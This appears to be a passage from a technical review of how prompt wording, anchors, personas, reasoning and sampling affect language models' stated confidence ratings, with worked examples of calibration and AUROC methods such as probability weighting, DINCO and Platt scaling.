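This rises with $p$, so the model still gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right. With a logarithmic score, the expected reward is $p+p\ln p+(1-p)\ln(1-p)$, which falls until $p$ reaches about 0.27. An answer with a 5% chance of being right would have a higher expected reward than one with a 25% chance, because the model can be almost certain that the 5% answer is wrong.

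A designer who can't train the model has to rely on the structure of the question. Forced choices and shared budgets both limit how many answers can reach the top, even if the model doesn't try to win. A designer could also show the model 20 of its answers and ask it to divide 100 points among them according to how sure it is of each, though none of these studies tested this. It would take one call instead of 100 or more comparisons. The points would rank answers only within their group of 20, so the groups would need to share a few reference answers to allow comparisons between them.

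## How prompt wording, example numbers and timing move the score

Two prompts with the same response scale can produce very different confidence ratings. Telling the model to be cautious, including an example number or asking for the rating at a different point may lower all the ratings together. These changes help to find errors only if they lower the ratings of wrong answers more than those of right ones.

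Suppose a new prompt makes the model in the 1,000-answer example rate every answer ten points lower.

| Answers | Accuracy | Old rating | New rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 96% | 100 | 90 |
| 600 | 85% | 95 | 85 |
| 150 | 60% | 90 | 80 |

The ECE falls from 0.115 to 0.045 and the Brier score from 0.142 to 0.129. The AUROC stays at 0.70 because the order of the answers by confidence doesn't change. A developer could get the same result by keeping the original prompt and subtracting ten from each rating in software. A lower calibration error is therefore a poor reason to prefer one wording to another, unless users will see the ratings and nobody can check them against known answers first.

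### The key word

To measure how much the wording of the confidence question matters, Xia and colleagues tested seven versions on 11 models and four sets of factual questions. In three versions, they asked for the "probability" that the answer is correct, on scales of 0 to 1, 0% to 100% and 0 to 10. In one they asked for "confidence", and in another for "certainty". In the last two, they offered 13 phrases ranging from "Almost No Chance" to "Almost Certain", once as a plain list and once as lettered options.

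They converted every reply to a number from 0 to 1, then took the standard deviation of each question's ratings across the seven versions. Their consistency score, which is one minus the average of these deviations, was 0.913, or an average deviation of about nine points on a 100-point scale. When they kept the confidence question fixed and reworded only the request for an answer, the score was 0.986, a deviation of about one and a half points.

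The conversion explains some of the nine points, because "Almost Certain" counts as 0.95. A model that gave the highest possible reply to all seven versions would still show a deviation of about two points. Ratings agreed more closely across changes to the scale or the key word than between numbers and phrases. Models with 32 billion parameters or fewer had the most trouble with the lettered options.

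A designer can't tell from the experiment which word to use, because the paper doesn't report calibration or AUROC for each version. The "confidence" and "certainty" versions also can't be compared directly, because one used a scale from 0 to 1 and the other a scale from 0 to 10.

An average can also hide large swings on single questions. Mistral-123B answered a trivia question about which element has the symbol Ti, using ten prompts that differed only in details such as "without explanation" or "with minimal words". All ten answers were equivalent, yet its confidence was 1 for five of them and 0 for the other five. Such cases are rare, but they are a good reason to freeze the whole prompt, including the part that asks for the answer, before setting a threshold.

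### Example numbers

Many confidence prompts contain numbers, such as a sample reply that ends in "Confidence: 85" or a note that 70 means moderately confident, and these could act as anchors. In the 1970s the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that people's estimates drift toward a number they have just seen, even an irrelevant one. Several recent studies have looked for the same drift in language models, but they measured estimates, counts and business decisions instead of confidence. They show how strong the effect can be, but its size may differ for confidence questions.

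*Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025) uses two experimental designs from psychology. In one, the model says whether a quantity is higher or lower than a given value, then estimates the quantity. For example, it is asked whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, then how many it has. In the other, the prompt mentions an unrelated number before the question, for example that a slot machine stopped on 114, and then asks how much a pelican weighs.

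For the first design, they asked each question 100 times with a high anchor and 100 times with a low one, then calculated

$$\text{anchor index}=\left|\frac{\text{median}_{\text{high}}-\text{median}_{\text{low}}}{\text{anchor}_{\text{high}}-\text{anchor}_{\text{low}}}\right|$$

If anchors of 500 and 2,500 led to median estimates of 900 and 1,700, the index would be 800/2,000, or 0.4. People usually score between 0.4 and 0.6. Depending on the model, 22% to 61% of the questions showed clear anchoring. For GPT-4o, the share was 37% when the anchor was part of the question and 13% when it was unrelated. A sample rating in a confidence prompt is more like an anchor that is part of the question, because it is on the scale the model has to use. The researchers had picked questions whose answers the models didn't know and that brought out anchoring well, so ordinary questions would probably show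 less anchoring.

The effect can be far stronger when the prompt states the number as a fact. Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, gave six models 123 short passages with three to seven language errors each and told them how many errors to find. The stated number was either two too low or two too high, a difference of four between the two prompts. The counts reported by GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 and two Claude models differed by 3.3 to 3.7 errors between the prompts, and those of two Gemini models by 0.2 or less.

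Telling the models the true number of errors made their counts look excellent but did little to help them find the errors. On 83 passages, a score for the count rose by 0.22 on average, while a score for the corrections rose by only 0.04. In one passage with four errors, GPT-4o had found one on its own. When told there were six, it repeated that one and made up five more.

An example rating makes no claim about the answer, so it should pull ratings less than the stated number did. If it pulled as hard, it would make a ceiling worse. The GPT and Claude models' own judgment accounted for only 6–18% of the movement in their responses, and the stated number accounted for the rest. With the same weighting, ratings of 100, 95 and 90 would move down the scale to within two points of each other, close to the example, and rounding could turn them into ties.

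Models that reason before they reply might resist anchors better, but the evidence is mixed. The two reasoning models tested by Huang and colleagues had the lowest anchoring rates, 22% and 25%, but GPT-4o was close behind at 27%. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) compared reasoning models with their closest non-reasoning relatives on business decisions, answered on 7- or 11-point scales. Anchors shifted the choices of all seven models, and letting the models think longer didn't reduce the shift. An instruction to restate every number in the prompt before answering reduced the shift on all five anchoring questions, but with so few questions this could still be chance (p = 0.057).

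The numeric prompt in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* defined 0, 70 and 100, yet Gemma 4 still wrote 100 for nearly every answer on MMLU-Pro. This suggests that describing an intermediate value doesn't necessarily draw ratings toward it. However, the prompt also described 100, and the study had no version without these descriptions for comparison.

It is safest to show the format with a placeholder, such as "(whole number)", instead of a sample rating. A designer who has to keep an example can run the pilot twice, once with 60 as the example and once with 90. If the mean rating follows the example, the example is acting as an anchor, and comparing the AUROCs of the two runs shows whether it also affects the ranking.

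### Personas

Asking a model to play a role can shift its stated confidence in much the same way. Xu, Wen and colleagues (*Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, 2025) had Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o play an expert in a subject, a layman or a randomly chosen person. In each role, the models answered science questions and separately estimated how many out of ten they would get right. The estimates were higher when the models played experts and lower when they played laymen, while accuracy stayed about the same.

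The models answered as well in the role of a layman as they had before, but gave lower estimates of their performance. Those estimates would be sensible for a real layman, who would get few of these questions right.

Llama and Claude also gave lower estimates when they played women than when they played men, while GPT-4o gave almost the same estimates for both. The results for race are hard to use because the paper describes Asian personas as more confident than others in one place and as underconfident in another.

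A system prompt that opens with "You are an expert physician" may therefore raise the ratings without improving the answers. Comparisons between scales may still hold when the role changes, as Dai and Wang's results with a forecaster prompt suggested, but thresholds should be rechecked. The study collected one estimate for every ten questions, so it can't show how roles affect the ranking of individual answers.

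### Cautious and confident instructions

Researchers can also ask for caution directly in the prompt. *SteerConf* (Zhou, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses five versions of a confidence prompt, from very cautious to very confident. *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026), a later paper that used the method, prints the added instructions. The cautious instructions tell the model that the decisions are important and that it should avoid giving a wrong answer with high confidence. The very cautious ones also tell it to "tend to give low confidence on almost all of the answers". The confident instructions instead warn against giving a right answer with low confidence.

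On a counting task with GPT-3.5, the very cautious prompt lowered the ratings and also brought them closer to the model's actual accuracy. Answers rated 100% were right about half the time with the neutral prompt and about 90% of the time with the very cautious one. With the very cautious prompt, answers rated 10% were right about 10% of the time. Zhou and colleagues report a 29% increase in AUROC and a 16% reduction in ECE. Xiong and colleagues had measured an AUROC of 0.541 for the same model and task, which left plenty of room for improvement.

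Perhaps the instruction works as a quota. If the model has to give low ratings to almost all its answers, it must select which few to rate highly. The result comes from one task and one old model, picked to illustrate the method, so a designer shouldn't count on the same gain.

The full method asks each question in all five versions and combines the replies:

$$c=\mu\times\kappa\times\frac{1}{1+\sigma/\mu}$$

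Here $\mu$ is the mean of the five ratings, $\sigma$ is their standard deviation, and $\kappa$ is the share of the five answers that agree with the most common one. Suppose two answers both get 95 with the neutral prompt, and the model gives the same answer every time:

| | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| Very cautious | 60 | 90 |
| Cautious | 80 | 95 |
| Neutral | 95 | 95 |
| Confident | 95 | 100 |
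| Very confident | 100 | 100 |
| Combined score | 0.73 | 0.92 |

These answers tied under the neutral prompt. The combined score separates them because only the first rating drops under pressure. If one of the five replies to the first question had contained a different answer, the first score would drop further, to 0.59.

On GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and GPT-4, the method did better than plain ratings. In the best cases, it cut ECE by 39.8% on GSM8K with GPT-3.5 and improved AUROC by 43.3% on the counting task with GPT-4. Two of the three factors in the formula can't exceed 1, so the combined score is never above the average rating. For an overconfident model, part of the calibration gain would come simply from lower scores.

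### Before, with or after the answer

The usual prompt asks for the answer and the confidence rating together. Xu and colleagues instead showed the model ten questions, asked how many it could answer correctly, and then had it answer them in a separate call. They compared this with two other formats. In one, the model rated each answer as it gave it, and in the other, it answered ten questions and then estimated how many it had got right.

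The table gives the average ECE over nine sets of physics, chemistry and biology questions, from high school to expert level. These averages were calculated from the published results for each set, because the paper's own averages for Claude and GPT-4o are swapped.

| Model | Rating with each answer | Estimate after answering ten | Estimate without answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.270 | 0.247 | 0.145 |
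| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.332 | 0.387 | 0.138 |
| GPT-4o | 0.232 | 0.179 | 0.132 |

The last two columns are the fairest to compare because both formats ask for a number out of ten. Leaving out the answers lowered the error for all three models.

Most of the gain came from hard questions, where the models had been far too confident. On college biology, Llama and Claude got around nine in ten right, and their ECE rose from 0.014 and 0.042 to 0.171 because their confidence estimates were now too low. This looks largely like an overall drop in confidence, though GPT-4o's estimates also began to track the difficulty of the question sets more closely.

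In a test on 100 SimpleQA questions, GPT-4o's mean confidence was 87% when it rated each answer and 25% when it estimated without answering. The corresponding accuracies were 31% and 36%. The paper gives an ECE of 0.06 for the second format, which must be wrong because ECE is never smaller than the gap between mean confidence and overall accuracy, here 0.11.

A model's estimate that it will get seven out of ten questions right doesn't identify which three it will get wrong. A designer could ask about one question at a time, but a rating given before the answer can reflect only how hard the question looks. Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma 3 stores a judgment of its answer just after writing it, so a rating given beforehand can't use that judgment.

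Xiong and colleagues generated an answer in one chat, then presented it in a new chat as a "possible answer" and asked how likely it was to be correct. They called this self-probing, reasoning that people spot other people's mistakes more easily than their own. On GPT-4, it improved on the basic prompt more consistently than the other prompts they tried. On GPT-3.5, the best prompt asked for several guesses with a probability for each. These prompts helped calibration more than discrimination, which stayed close to chance on average.

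### Whose answer it is

A fresh chat removes both the model's earlier work and any sign that the answer is its own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues isolated the second change more closely by putting the same answer either in the model's earlier reply or in the user's message, then asking for a rating.

Six open models rated MMLU answers higher when the answers appeared as their own, by an average of 18 percentage points when they used percentages and 27 when they used phrases. With percentages, the difference was 35 points for Qwen3 30B but less than two for Llama 3.1 70B. GPT-5.2 also rated the answers higher, by 11 points with percentages and 22 with phrases. Models often agree with their users, which would have led to the opposite result.

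Moving the answer to the user's message lowered the average ECE of the percentages by 0.179. Any change that lowers ratings has an advantage on the MMLU test, because three of the four rated options are always wrong. But the average ECE of the percentages also fell on questions without listed options, by 0.080 on GSM8K and 0.148 on an open-ended version of MMLU.

The wording changed along with the speaker, from "your answer" to "the answer", so the pronoun may account for some of the effect. The paper doesn't report AUROC. Its plots of individual ratings show no clear separation between right and wrong answers, apart from a group of wrong answers that were rated near zero when presented as the user's and up to 60% when presented as the model's own. Some of the change may therefore help to catch errors, but most of it looks like a general drop in ratings for right and wrong answers alike.

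The change costs one extra call, with a message along these lines:

> Here is a question and an answer to it.
> Question: Which planet has the shortest day?
> Answer: Jupiter
>
> From 0 to 100, how confident are you that the answer is correct? Reply with a whole number only.

### Reasoning before the rating

There is better evidence that giving the model room to reason improves the ranking. Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, tested DeepSeek R1-32B on 270 questions about facts and mathematics. They fixed how long the model reasoned before giving its answer and confidence rating. Their software cut the reasoning off at the limit and, if the model tried to stop early, added the word "Wait" to make it continue.

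The ratings had an AUROC of 0.56 without reasoning and 0.80 with 100 to 500 tokens of reasoning. Mean confidence stayed at about 95% for right answers and fell to about 80% for wrong ones. Both averages are still near the top of the scale, so the improvement would have looked small in a histogram alone.

Accuracy rose as well, from 41% to 63%, which makes the overall result harder to interpret. The 126 factual questions give a cleaner comparison:

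| Factual questions | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 51% | 0.66 |
| About 200 tokens of reasoning | 53% | 0.84 |
| Spread of ten sampled answers | 47% | 0.89 |

Reasoning hardly changed how many of these the model got right, but it greatly improved the ratings. By Hanley and McNeil's formula, the gain of 0.18 is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The last row uses semantic entropy, which groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely they scatter. This method used slightly fewer tokens in total than the 200-token reasoning and ranked the answers a little better.

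Podolak and Verma conclude that the model has no hidden confidence to report and must first explore possible answers in writing. Their evidence is that a second model could reconstruct very similar ratings from the reasoning text alone. The first half of this conclusion goes too far, because a poor written rating doesn't show that the model lacks an internal signal. Miao and Ungar used probes to find such signals in other models. DeepSeek R1 was also trained to reason at length, so removing its reasoning entirely may have made it unusually bad at rating itself.

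Step-by-step reasoning doesn't always help a model rate its correct answers above its wrong ones. When Xiong and colleagues asked older models to think step by step, calibration often improved because accuracy rose while the ratings stayed high. Across five sets of questions, GPT-3.5's AUROC averaged 0.564 with step-by-step reasoning and 0.652 when the prompt instead asked for several guesses. Reasoning toward a single answer may turn up little evidence against it, whereas listing alternatives shows which other answers are plausible. A designer could combine the two by asking the model to consider another answer before it rates the first.

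### Asking about effort or ability

A prompt can ask models to rate something other than confidence. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models complete 38 kinds of task and then give seven ratings from 1 to 10. These covered confidence, effort, understanding, ability and three qualities closer to emotion, such as how pleasant the task was. The researchers then tested how well each rating separated failures from successes, counting low effort as a sign of success.

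Effort and ability ratings usually did better than confidence, while the emotional ratings added little. The best alternative rating beat confidence by 7 to 10 percentage points of AUROC on average, depending on task difficulty and on whether the models were open or commercial. These averages somewhat overstate the advantage, because picking the best of six ratings after seeing the results will select some that scored well by chance. Still, effort was most often the best rating, and on average it also had the lowest calibration error and the highest resolution.

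Asking about effort may avoid part of the ceiling because the question isn't about whether the answer is correct. If training rewards a model for sounding sure, it should raise confidence ratings more than it lowers effort ratings. The study didn't test this explanation, but it found that larger models reported less effort than smaller ones on the same tasks, as expected if effort ratings reflect how hard a task is for each model.

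The AUROCs pool very different tasks, from coding to proverbs, so a rating can score well just by separating hard kinds of task from easy ones. Bhattacharyya and colleagues checked for this and found that confidence was rarely the best rating within a single subject area either, and that the effort and ability ratings mostly stayed useful after a correction for difficulty. Effort was usually the best rating for reasoning tasks, while confidence and ability did better for factual recall. Effort probably helps less with recall because a model can retrieve a wrong fact as easily as a right one.

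Averaging all seven ratings gave an AUROC 0.07 to 0.12 lower than using confidence alone. A model trained on past results to weight the ratings beat confidence alone by 0.05 to 0.17 with the best method, but training it requires answers with known results.

The researchers also had models think about these qualities before answering hard questions, with permission to decline. Claude 4.5 Sonnet got 28% right when it had to answer everything. Of the questions it chose to answer, it got 35% right after considering its confidence and 39% after considering the effort required. A model can raise this figure by declining more often, but considering effort also scored higher on a measure that penalizes needless refusals (0.594 against 0.487). Gemini 3.0 Flash hardly changed its behavior under any of the prompts, although its ratings helped predict which questions it would get wrong. For such a model,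 it's better to collect the rating and have software apply the threshold for declining.

Adding an effort rating to an existing prompt takes one line. The designer should put it before the confidence question, as the researchers did to keep confidence from influencing the other ratings. The designer should also reverse the effort scale before calculating AUROC.

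## Getting a finer score out of the same question

When a pilot shows hundreds of answers tied at 95 but the question and scale have to stay as they are, the designer can look for more information outside the printed number. Possible sources are the probabilities the model assigns to the digits, repeated replies to the same question, the model's ratings of rival answers, and records of past accuracy.

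### Weighting the rating by its token probabilities

Software that prints only the most probable rating discards the probabilities of the others. Suppose a model prints 95 for two answers. For the first answer, its probabilities were 0.6 for 95, 0.3 for 100 and 0.1 for 90. For the second, they were 0.5 for 95, 0.2 for 90 and 0.3 for 70. The probability-weighted averages are 96 and 86.5, so the two answers no longer tie. *TrustJudge* (2025), a paper on models that grade text, proves that such averages can separate cases with the same most probable score.

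Merdjanovska and colleagues, who had found most ratings crowded on a few values, applied this idea to confidence. Their models write numbers one digit at a time, so they weight each digit separately:

$$\hat c=\sum_{d=0}^{9}10d\,P(x_1=d)+\sum_{d=0}^{9}d\,P(x_2=d)$$

Here $x_1$ is the tens digit and $x_2$ the units digit. Suppose the model writes 95. For the tens digit, it gave 9 a probability of 0.7 and 8 a probability of 0.3, which contributes 63 + 24 = 87. For the units digit, it gave 5 a probability of 0.6 and 0 a probability of 0.4, which contributes 3, so the weighted rating is 90.

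Qwen3-32B wrote at most 12 distinct ratings on any of the four datasets, while the weighted scores took at least 630 distinct values. On average, the stepwise AUARC rose from 0.713 to 0.736 and the AUROC from 0.661 to 0.670. The ECE barely changed, from 0.235 to 0.234. The method needs no extra queries, because the probabilities come with the same reply.

The rise in AUARC overstates the benefit, because even adding a random decimal to every rating would break the ties and improve the stepwise curve. Random decimals would not change the AUROC on average, so the 0.009 gain in AUROC better indicates how much new information the weighting added.

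The same caution applies to the movie reviews in SST-2. With weighted scores, a developer could reach 98% accuracy by rejecting 28.1% of the sentences, compared with 39.7% using the written ratings. Judging from the published figures, the two nearest cutoffs on the written ratings kept 667 sentences with 14 errors and 527 sentences with 7. Rejecting a random 22 of the 140 sentences between those cutoffs would also reach 98% on average, with only 26% rejected. The weighted score made the cutoff easier to adjust, but there is little sign that it helped find more errors on this dataset.

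Better evidence that ties hide information comes from models that grade text. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, had models score two replies separately from 1 to 9 and compared the scores with people's preferences. The most probable scores tied in 17% of pairs for GPT-4o and 35% for Llama-3.1-8B. In those tied pairs, the probability-weighted average was higher for the reply people preferred 72% and 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Liu, James and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeMoE*, likewise found that weighted scores usually did better than printed ones. Both studies used ratings of quality, so the gain for ratings of confidence may differ.

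Weighting helps less when the model reasons before giving a score. When GPT-4o explained its judgment first, the standard deviation of its score distribution fell from 0.103 to 0.039 of the scale. For Llama-3.1-8B, weighting raised accuracy by 7.1 percentage points without an explanation and by 3.1 with one. Designers may face a trade-off, because Podolak and Verma found that reasoning made the written confidence ratings themselves much more informative.

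The digit formula is also approximate, because it uses the same probabilities for the units digit after an 8 as after a 9. The model gave those probabilities after writing 9, and an ordinary reply doesn't show what it would have written after 8. In the example, the exact average must lie between 89.1 and 91.8, so the error is small.

A rating of 100 causes more trouble, because it has three digits and the formula handles only two. If a model gives 95 a probability of 0.6 and 100 a probability of 0.4, the correct average is 97. The formula treats the 1 in 100 as a tens digit and gives 54 + 4 + 5 = 63. If the model prints 100, the score could fall to about 10, which would put the answers it is most confident in at the bottom of the ranking. Qwen3-32B never wrote more than 98 on SST-2, but the formula would give meaningless scores for a model like Gemini 3.1 Pro, which wrote 100 on two thirds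 of the questions.

A scale from 0 to 9 avoids this, since every rating is one digit. If the model has a single token for each whole number up to 100, the software can average over those tokens directly. *ConfTuner* (2025), a method for training models to state their confidence, computes the probabilities this way. Tokenizers differ, so the designer has to check how the model splits numbers. *Expected Value Alignment for Generative Reward Modeling in Formal Mathematics Verification* (2026) gives the example of 3.85, in which "85" may be one token or two.

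All of this requires token probabilities. Merdjanovska and colleagues list OpenAI, Claude and Amazon's Bedrock among the services that don't return them. But Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025) obtained them from GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, so access depends on the model and the service.

### Averaging several ratings

A designer who gets only text from the model can ask the same question several times with random sampling and average the ratings. If the model doesn't use reasoning and its answer stays the same, this is a slow way to estimate the token-weighted average. The table shows Merdjanovska and colleagues' results, with token use measured relative to an answer with no rating.

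| Score (Qwen3-32B) | AUROC | ECE | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single written rating | 0.661 | 0.235 | 1.7 |
| Rating weighted by token probabilities | 0.670 | 0.234 | 1.7 |
| Mean of four sampled ratings | 0.678 | 0.238 | 6.8 |
| Two guesses, each with a rating | 0.689 | 0.202 | 2.3 |

Averaging raised AUROC by 0.017 but cost four times as much as a single rating. The gain for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was slightly smaller, from 0.691 to 0.705. Averaging therefore makes sense mainly when token probabilities are unavailable and errors have serious consequences.

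Repeated sampling is more useful for models that reason first, because the model works through the problem again for each sample. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) tested three open reasoning models on 17 sets of questions. They took the most common answer and averaged the confidence ratings from the samples with that answer. They also tried a combined score that gives equal weight to this average and the share of samples that agree.

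| AUROC | One rating | Mean rating, eight samples | Combined score, two samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.713 | 0.814 | 0.842 |
| Other sciences | 0.738 | 0.783 | 0.802 |
| Humanities | 0.685 | 0.726 | 0.749 |

Most of the gain from averaging came within five samples. The figure for mathematics depends on a set of only 60 competition problems, where the AUROC rose by 15 points, compared with 6 and 9 points on the two larger sets.

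The combined score from two samples did better than the average rating from eight. When two answers are both rated 95, the combined score is 0.975 if they agree and 0.725 if they disagree. Disagreement is strong evidence of an error because at most one of two different answers can be right, and the ratings alone don't show whether the answers agree.

Agreement fails when the model makes the same mistake every time. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, put 99 trivia questions to DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 and sampled three extra answers to each. For four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Claude's eight, all three extra answers repeated the error. The written ratings alone had AUROCs of 0.956 for DeepSeek and 0.937 for Claude. Averaging them with agreement gave 0.973 and 0.926, but with so few errors these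 changes are well within chance. Calculation slips probably vary more between samples than false beliefs about trivia, which would explain why the combined score did best in mathematics.

Researchers can also average ratings across models instead of samples. In Cacioli's study of small models, the average rating across models correlated at 0.50 with question difficulty, even though each model's own ratings failed the screen.

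### Asking for rival answers

The prompt with two guesses had the highest AUROC in the first table, although 93% of its ratings still fell on five values. It evidently improved the ratings without making them finer.

Asking for a longer list of guesses can make results worse. When Wang and Stengel-Eskin asked four small models for ten guesses with probabilities, three had a lower AUROC on TriviaQA than when asked for a single rating. For Qwen3-8B, it fell from 0.791 to 0.604. They point out that with all the candidates in context, a model can make the probabilities add up by simple arithmetic, which hides any inconsistency in its judgments.

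Their own method, DINCO (Distractor-Normalized Coherence), brings the inconsistency into the open:

1. The model answers the question.
2. It generates several rival answers.
3. In separate calls, it rates its confidence in each answer on its own.
4. The software divides the main answer's rating by the total.

One test question asks how many years Mohamed Abdelaziz Djaït served as Mufti of Tunisia. The correct answer is three, but GPT-4.1 answered two and rated its confidence at 100%. It also gave 100% to one, three, four, six, seven, eight and nine years, and 80% to five and ten. Counting 100% as 1, the ten ratings add up to 9.60, or 9.56 after a small adjustment for overlap between answers. Dividing the original rating by this total gives a corrected confidence of 1.00/9.56, or about 10%. If the model had given every other answer 0%, the total would have been 1 and the confidence would have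 stayed at 100%, so the correction can give very different scores to two answers that were both rated 100%.

The adjustment matters when rivals overlap. "Jupiter" and "the planet Jupiter" would otherwise count as competitors, and a correct answer rated 100% would drop to 50%. A second, much smaller model judges whether each pair of answers agrees or conflicts, and the software gives less weight to rivals that repeat one another or don't contradict the main answer. The full formula is

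$$\hat c_0=\frac{c_0}{\max\left(1,\;c_0+\sum_i c_i\,u_i\,k_i\right)}$$

where $c_0$ is the rating of the main answer, $c_i$ the rating of rival $i$, $u_i$ its weight for uniqueness and $k_i$ its weight for contradicting the main answer. The 1 in the denominator prevents the method from raising a rating when the model doubts every candidate. Without the weights, the AUROC in one test fell from 0.853 to 0.778.

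Wang and Stengel-Eskin attribute the inflated totals to suggestibility, meaning that a model that knows little about a topic is more willing to accept a claim after seeing it in the prompt. To test this, they had Qwen3-8B judge ten candidate answers to each of 1,000 trivia questions. The total confidence had a higher mean and median on questions the model had answered wrongly. They found the same for GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA and for claims in biographies.

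This pattern makes the division useful, whatever the pattern's cause. It is weaker evidence of suggestibility, because the experiment had no condition in which the model judged an answer without seeing it. A model that found several birth years plausible from the start could produce the same totals. Wrong answers are also only a rough sign of missing knowledge, and many of their totals were close to zero.

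Dividing written ratings by the total raised the AUROC on TriviaQA for all four small models, for example from 0.791 to 0.870 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.731 to 0.787 for Gemma 3 4B. The complete method averages the divided rating with agreement among sampled answers. It uses about ten calls in total and nearly eliminates ties. In a version that used token probabilities, 99.8% of pairs of answers had different scores, compared with 83.2% for agreement among 100 samples.

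The results are less impressive for stronger models that return only text. On the difficult SimpleQA questions, the complete method had an ECE of 0.161 for GPT-4.1 and 0.079 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, far below the ten-guess prompt. But it was worse at catching errors than plain agreement among ten samples, with AUROCs of 0.605 and 0.697 compared with 0.750 and 0.748. Perhaps these models accept so many rival answers on hard questions that the division lowers the scores of right and wrong answers alike.

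### Correcting the level with labeled data

If a developer has answers with known results, the simplest correction is to fit a function from the rating to the observed accuracy. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve with two parameters:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a+br)}}$$

Here $r$ is the rating and $p$ is the corrected confidence. Fitted to the 1,000-answer example, the formula turns ratings of 100, 95 and 90 into 95.7%, 85.2% and 59.6%, almost exactly the true accuracies of 96%, 85% and 60%. Isotonic regression gives the true accuracies exactly, because they already rise with the rating.

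Like any relabeling, both methods compute the corrected value from the rating alone, so they give all 600 answers rated 95 the same value and can't separate the 90 wrong ones from the 510 right ones. More labeled data makes that value more precise but doesn't break the ties.

A second input can break ties between answers with the same stated confidence. Suppose the developer asks the model to answer each of the 600 questions tied at 95 once more. The second answer matches the first on 500 questions, and 460 of those answers are right. It differs on the other 100, where only 50 of the first answers are right. The developer can then use the labeled data to correct the confidence to 92% where the answers match and 50% where they differ, which raises the AUROC for all 1,000 answers from 0.70 to 0.78. The fitted function could also use an effort rating or the subject of the question as an input.

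Labeling errors can distort the correction. In the study by Meyer and colleagues, a program checked answers against a list and marked 26 as wrong. Seven of those were right, and two more were answers to a question whose correct answer is disputed. A right answer marked wrong looks just like an overconfident error, so it lowers the corrected confidence. It helps to read every apparent error at the highest ratings before fitting the correction.

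A correction is also specific to the prompt that produced the scores. When Meyer and colleagues had the models rate the same answers again using equivalent questions, 4% to 9% of them crossed a threshold of 0.8. The developer should refit the correction whenever the wording changes.

### When the comparison depends on the measurement

A developer with access to token probabilities could use the probability of the answer itself instead of the written rating. Published comparisons disagree about which is better. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* shows that part of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure the answer's probability.

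The study covers 20 combinations of five open models and four question sets. In each, it holds the answers, written ratings and labels fixed and varies the prompt that precedes the answer when computing the token score, the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities. The token score had an average AUROC of 0.568 when the answer followed the bare question and 0.757 when it followed the prompt that had produced it, compared with 0.702 for the written ratings. The choice of prompt clearly changed which signal had the higher AUROC in 8 of the 20 combinations.

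Most of the change came from the instruction to give only a short answer. Without that instruction, a chat model would often start with a full sentence, so it is presumably unlikely to open with just "Jupiter", however sure it is of the answer. The average token score was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the original prompt. Corrections fitted under one of these prompts failed under the other. With isotonic regression, the Brier score was about 0.32 in both directions, worse than the 0.25 that a constant rating of 50% would score.

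Some researchers compute the token score on the dataset's reference answer instead of the model's own answer. Under the original prompt, this lowered the average token score from 0.732 to 0.273 but raised its AUROC to 0.783. Comparing this score with the written rating is unfair, because the rating and the label still refer to the model's answer. Scoring the reference answer also requires the answer key, which isn't available when a system is in use.

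Written ratings have a similar weakness when the model rates an answer that someone else supplies. On trivia questions, the models were on average 11 points more confident in the standard form of a correct answer than in another accepted form. A system that checks answers from several sources should put them in a common form first.

### Choosing by access

If token probabilities are available, the designer can record both the distribution over ratings and the probability of the answer from the same reply, at no extra cost. The answer's probability should be taken under the prompt that produced the answer. A pilot can show whether one of the two scores or a combination ranks the answers best.

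If the budget allows several calls per question, generating a second full answer is usually more useful than rating the first one again. The system can do this only for answers tied at the most common rating, which in the 1,000-answer example means 600 extra calls instead of 1,000. Rating rival answers separately is worth trying where models keep repeating the same false answer, and pairwise comparisons can also split ties, but both methods need many more calls.

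Labeled data can correct the level of any of these scores and set the weights for combining them. It can also show that a rating doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. In *Elicitation format changes zero-shot classification accuracy in a medical vision-language model* (2026), a model's stated confidence in its labels for images of bowel tissue had an AUROC of 0.4975, no better than chance, so no correction of that rating could help a pathologist find the errors.

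A designer who gets only one text reply per question and has no labels has few options. One is to ask for two guesses, which costs about a third more than asking for a single rating and improved both calibration and discrimination in tests by Merdjanovska and colleagues.

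## What holds across model families

A format chosen on one model will eventually have to run on another, because providers retire models and developers switch to cheaper ones. Some results carry over. For example, Dai and Wang's 0–20 scale ranked first for all seven of their models. Others depend heavily on the model. Pairwise comparisons added about six points of area for Llama 3.1 405B but only one for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

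### Numbers and hedges in 80 models

In *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest comparison, testing 80 models with 0.6 to 671 billion parameters on MMLU-Pro. Their prompt asked for a short explanation, an option letter and a confidence from 0 to 100, and told the model to hedge its wording if it was unsure. They took three scores from each reply. The first was the written number, and the second was the average token probability. For the third, they deleted the number and had LLaMA-4-Maverick rate from 0 to 1 how certain the remaining text sounded. All three scores refer to the same answer, so differences in accuracy can't explain why one does better.

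On average, the hedging score had the best AUROC and ECE, roughly 10% better than the next best method. The paper says that hedging consistently performs best, but its results for individual models are more mixed.

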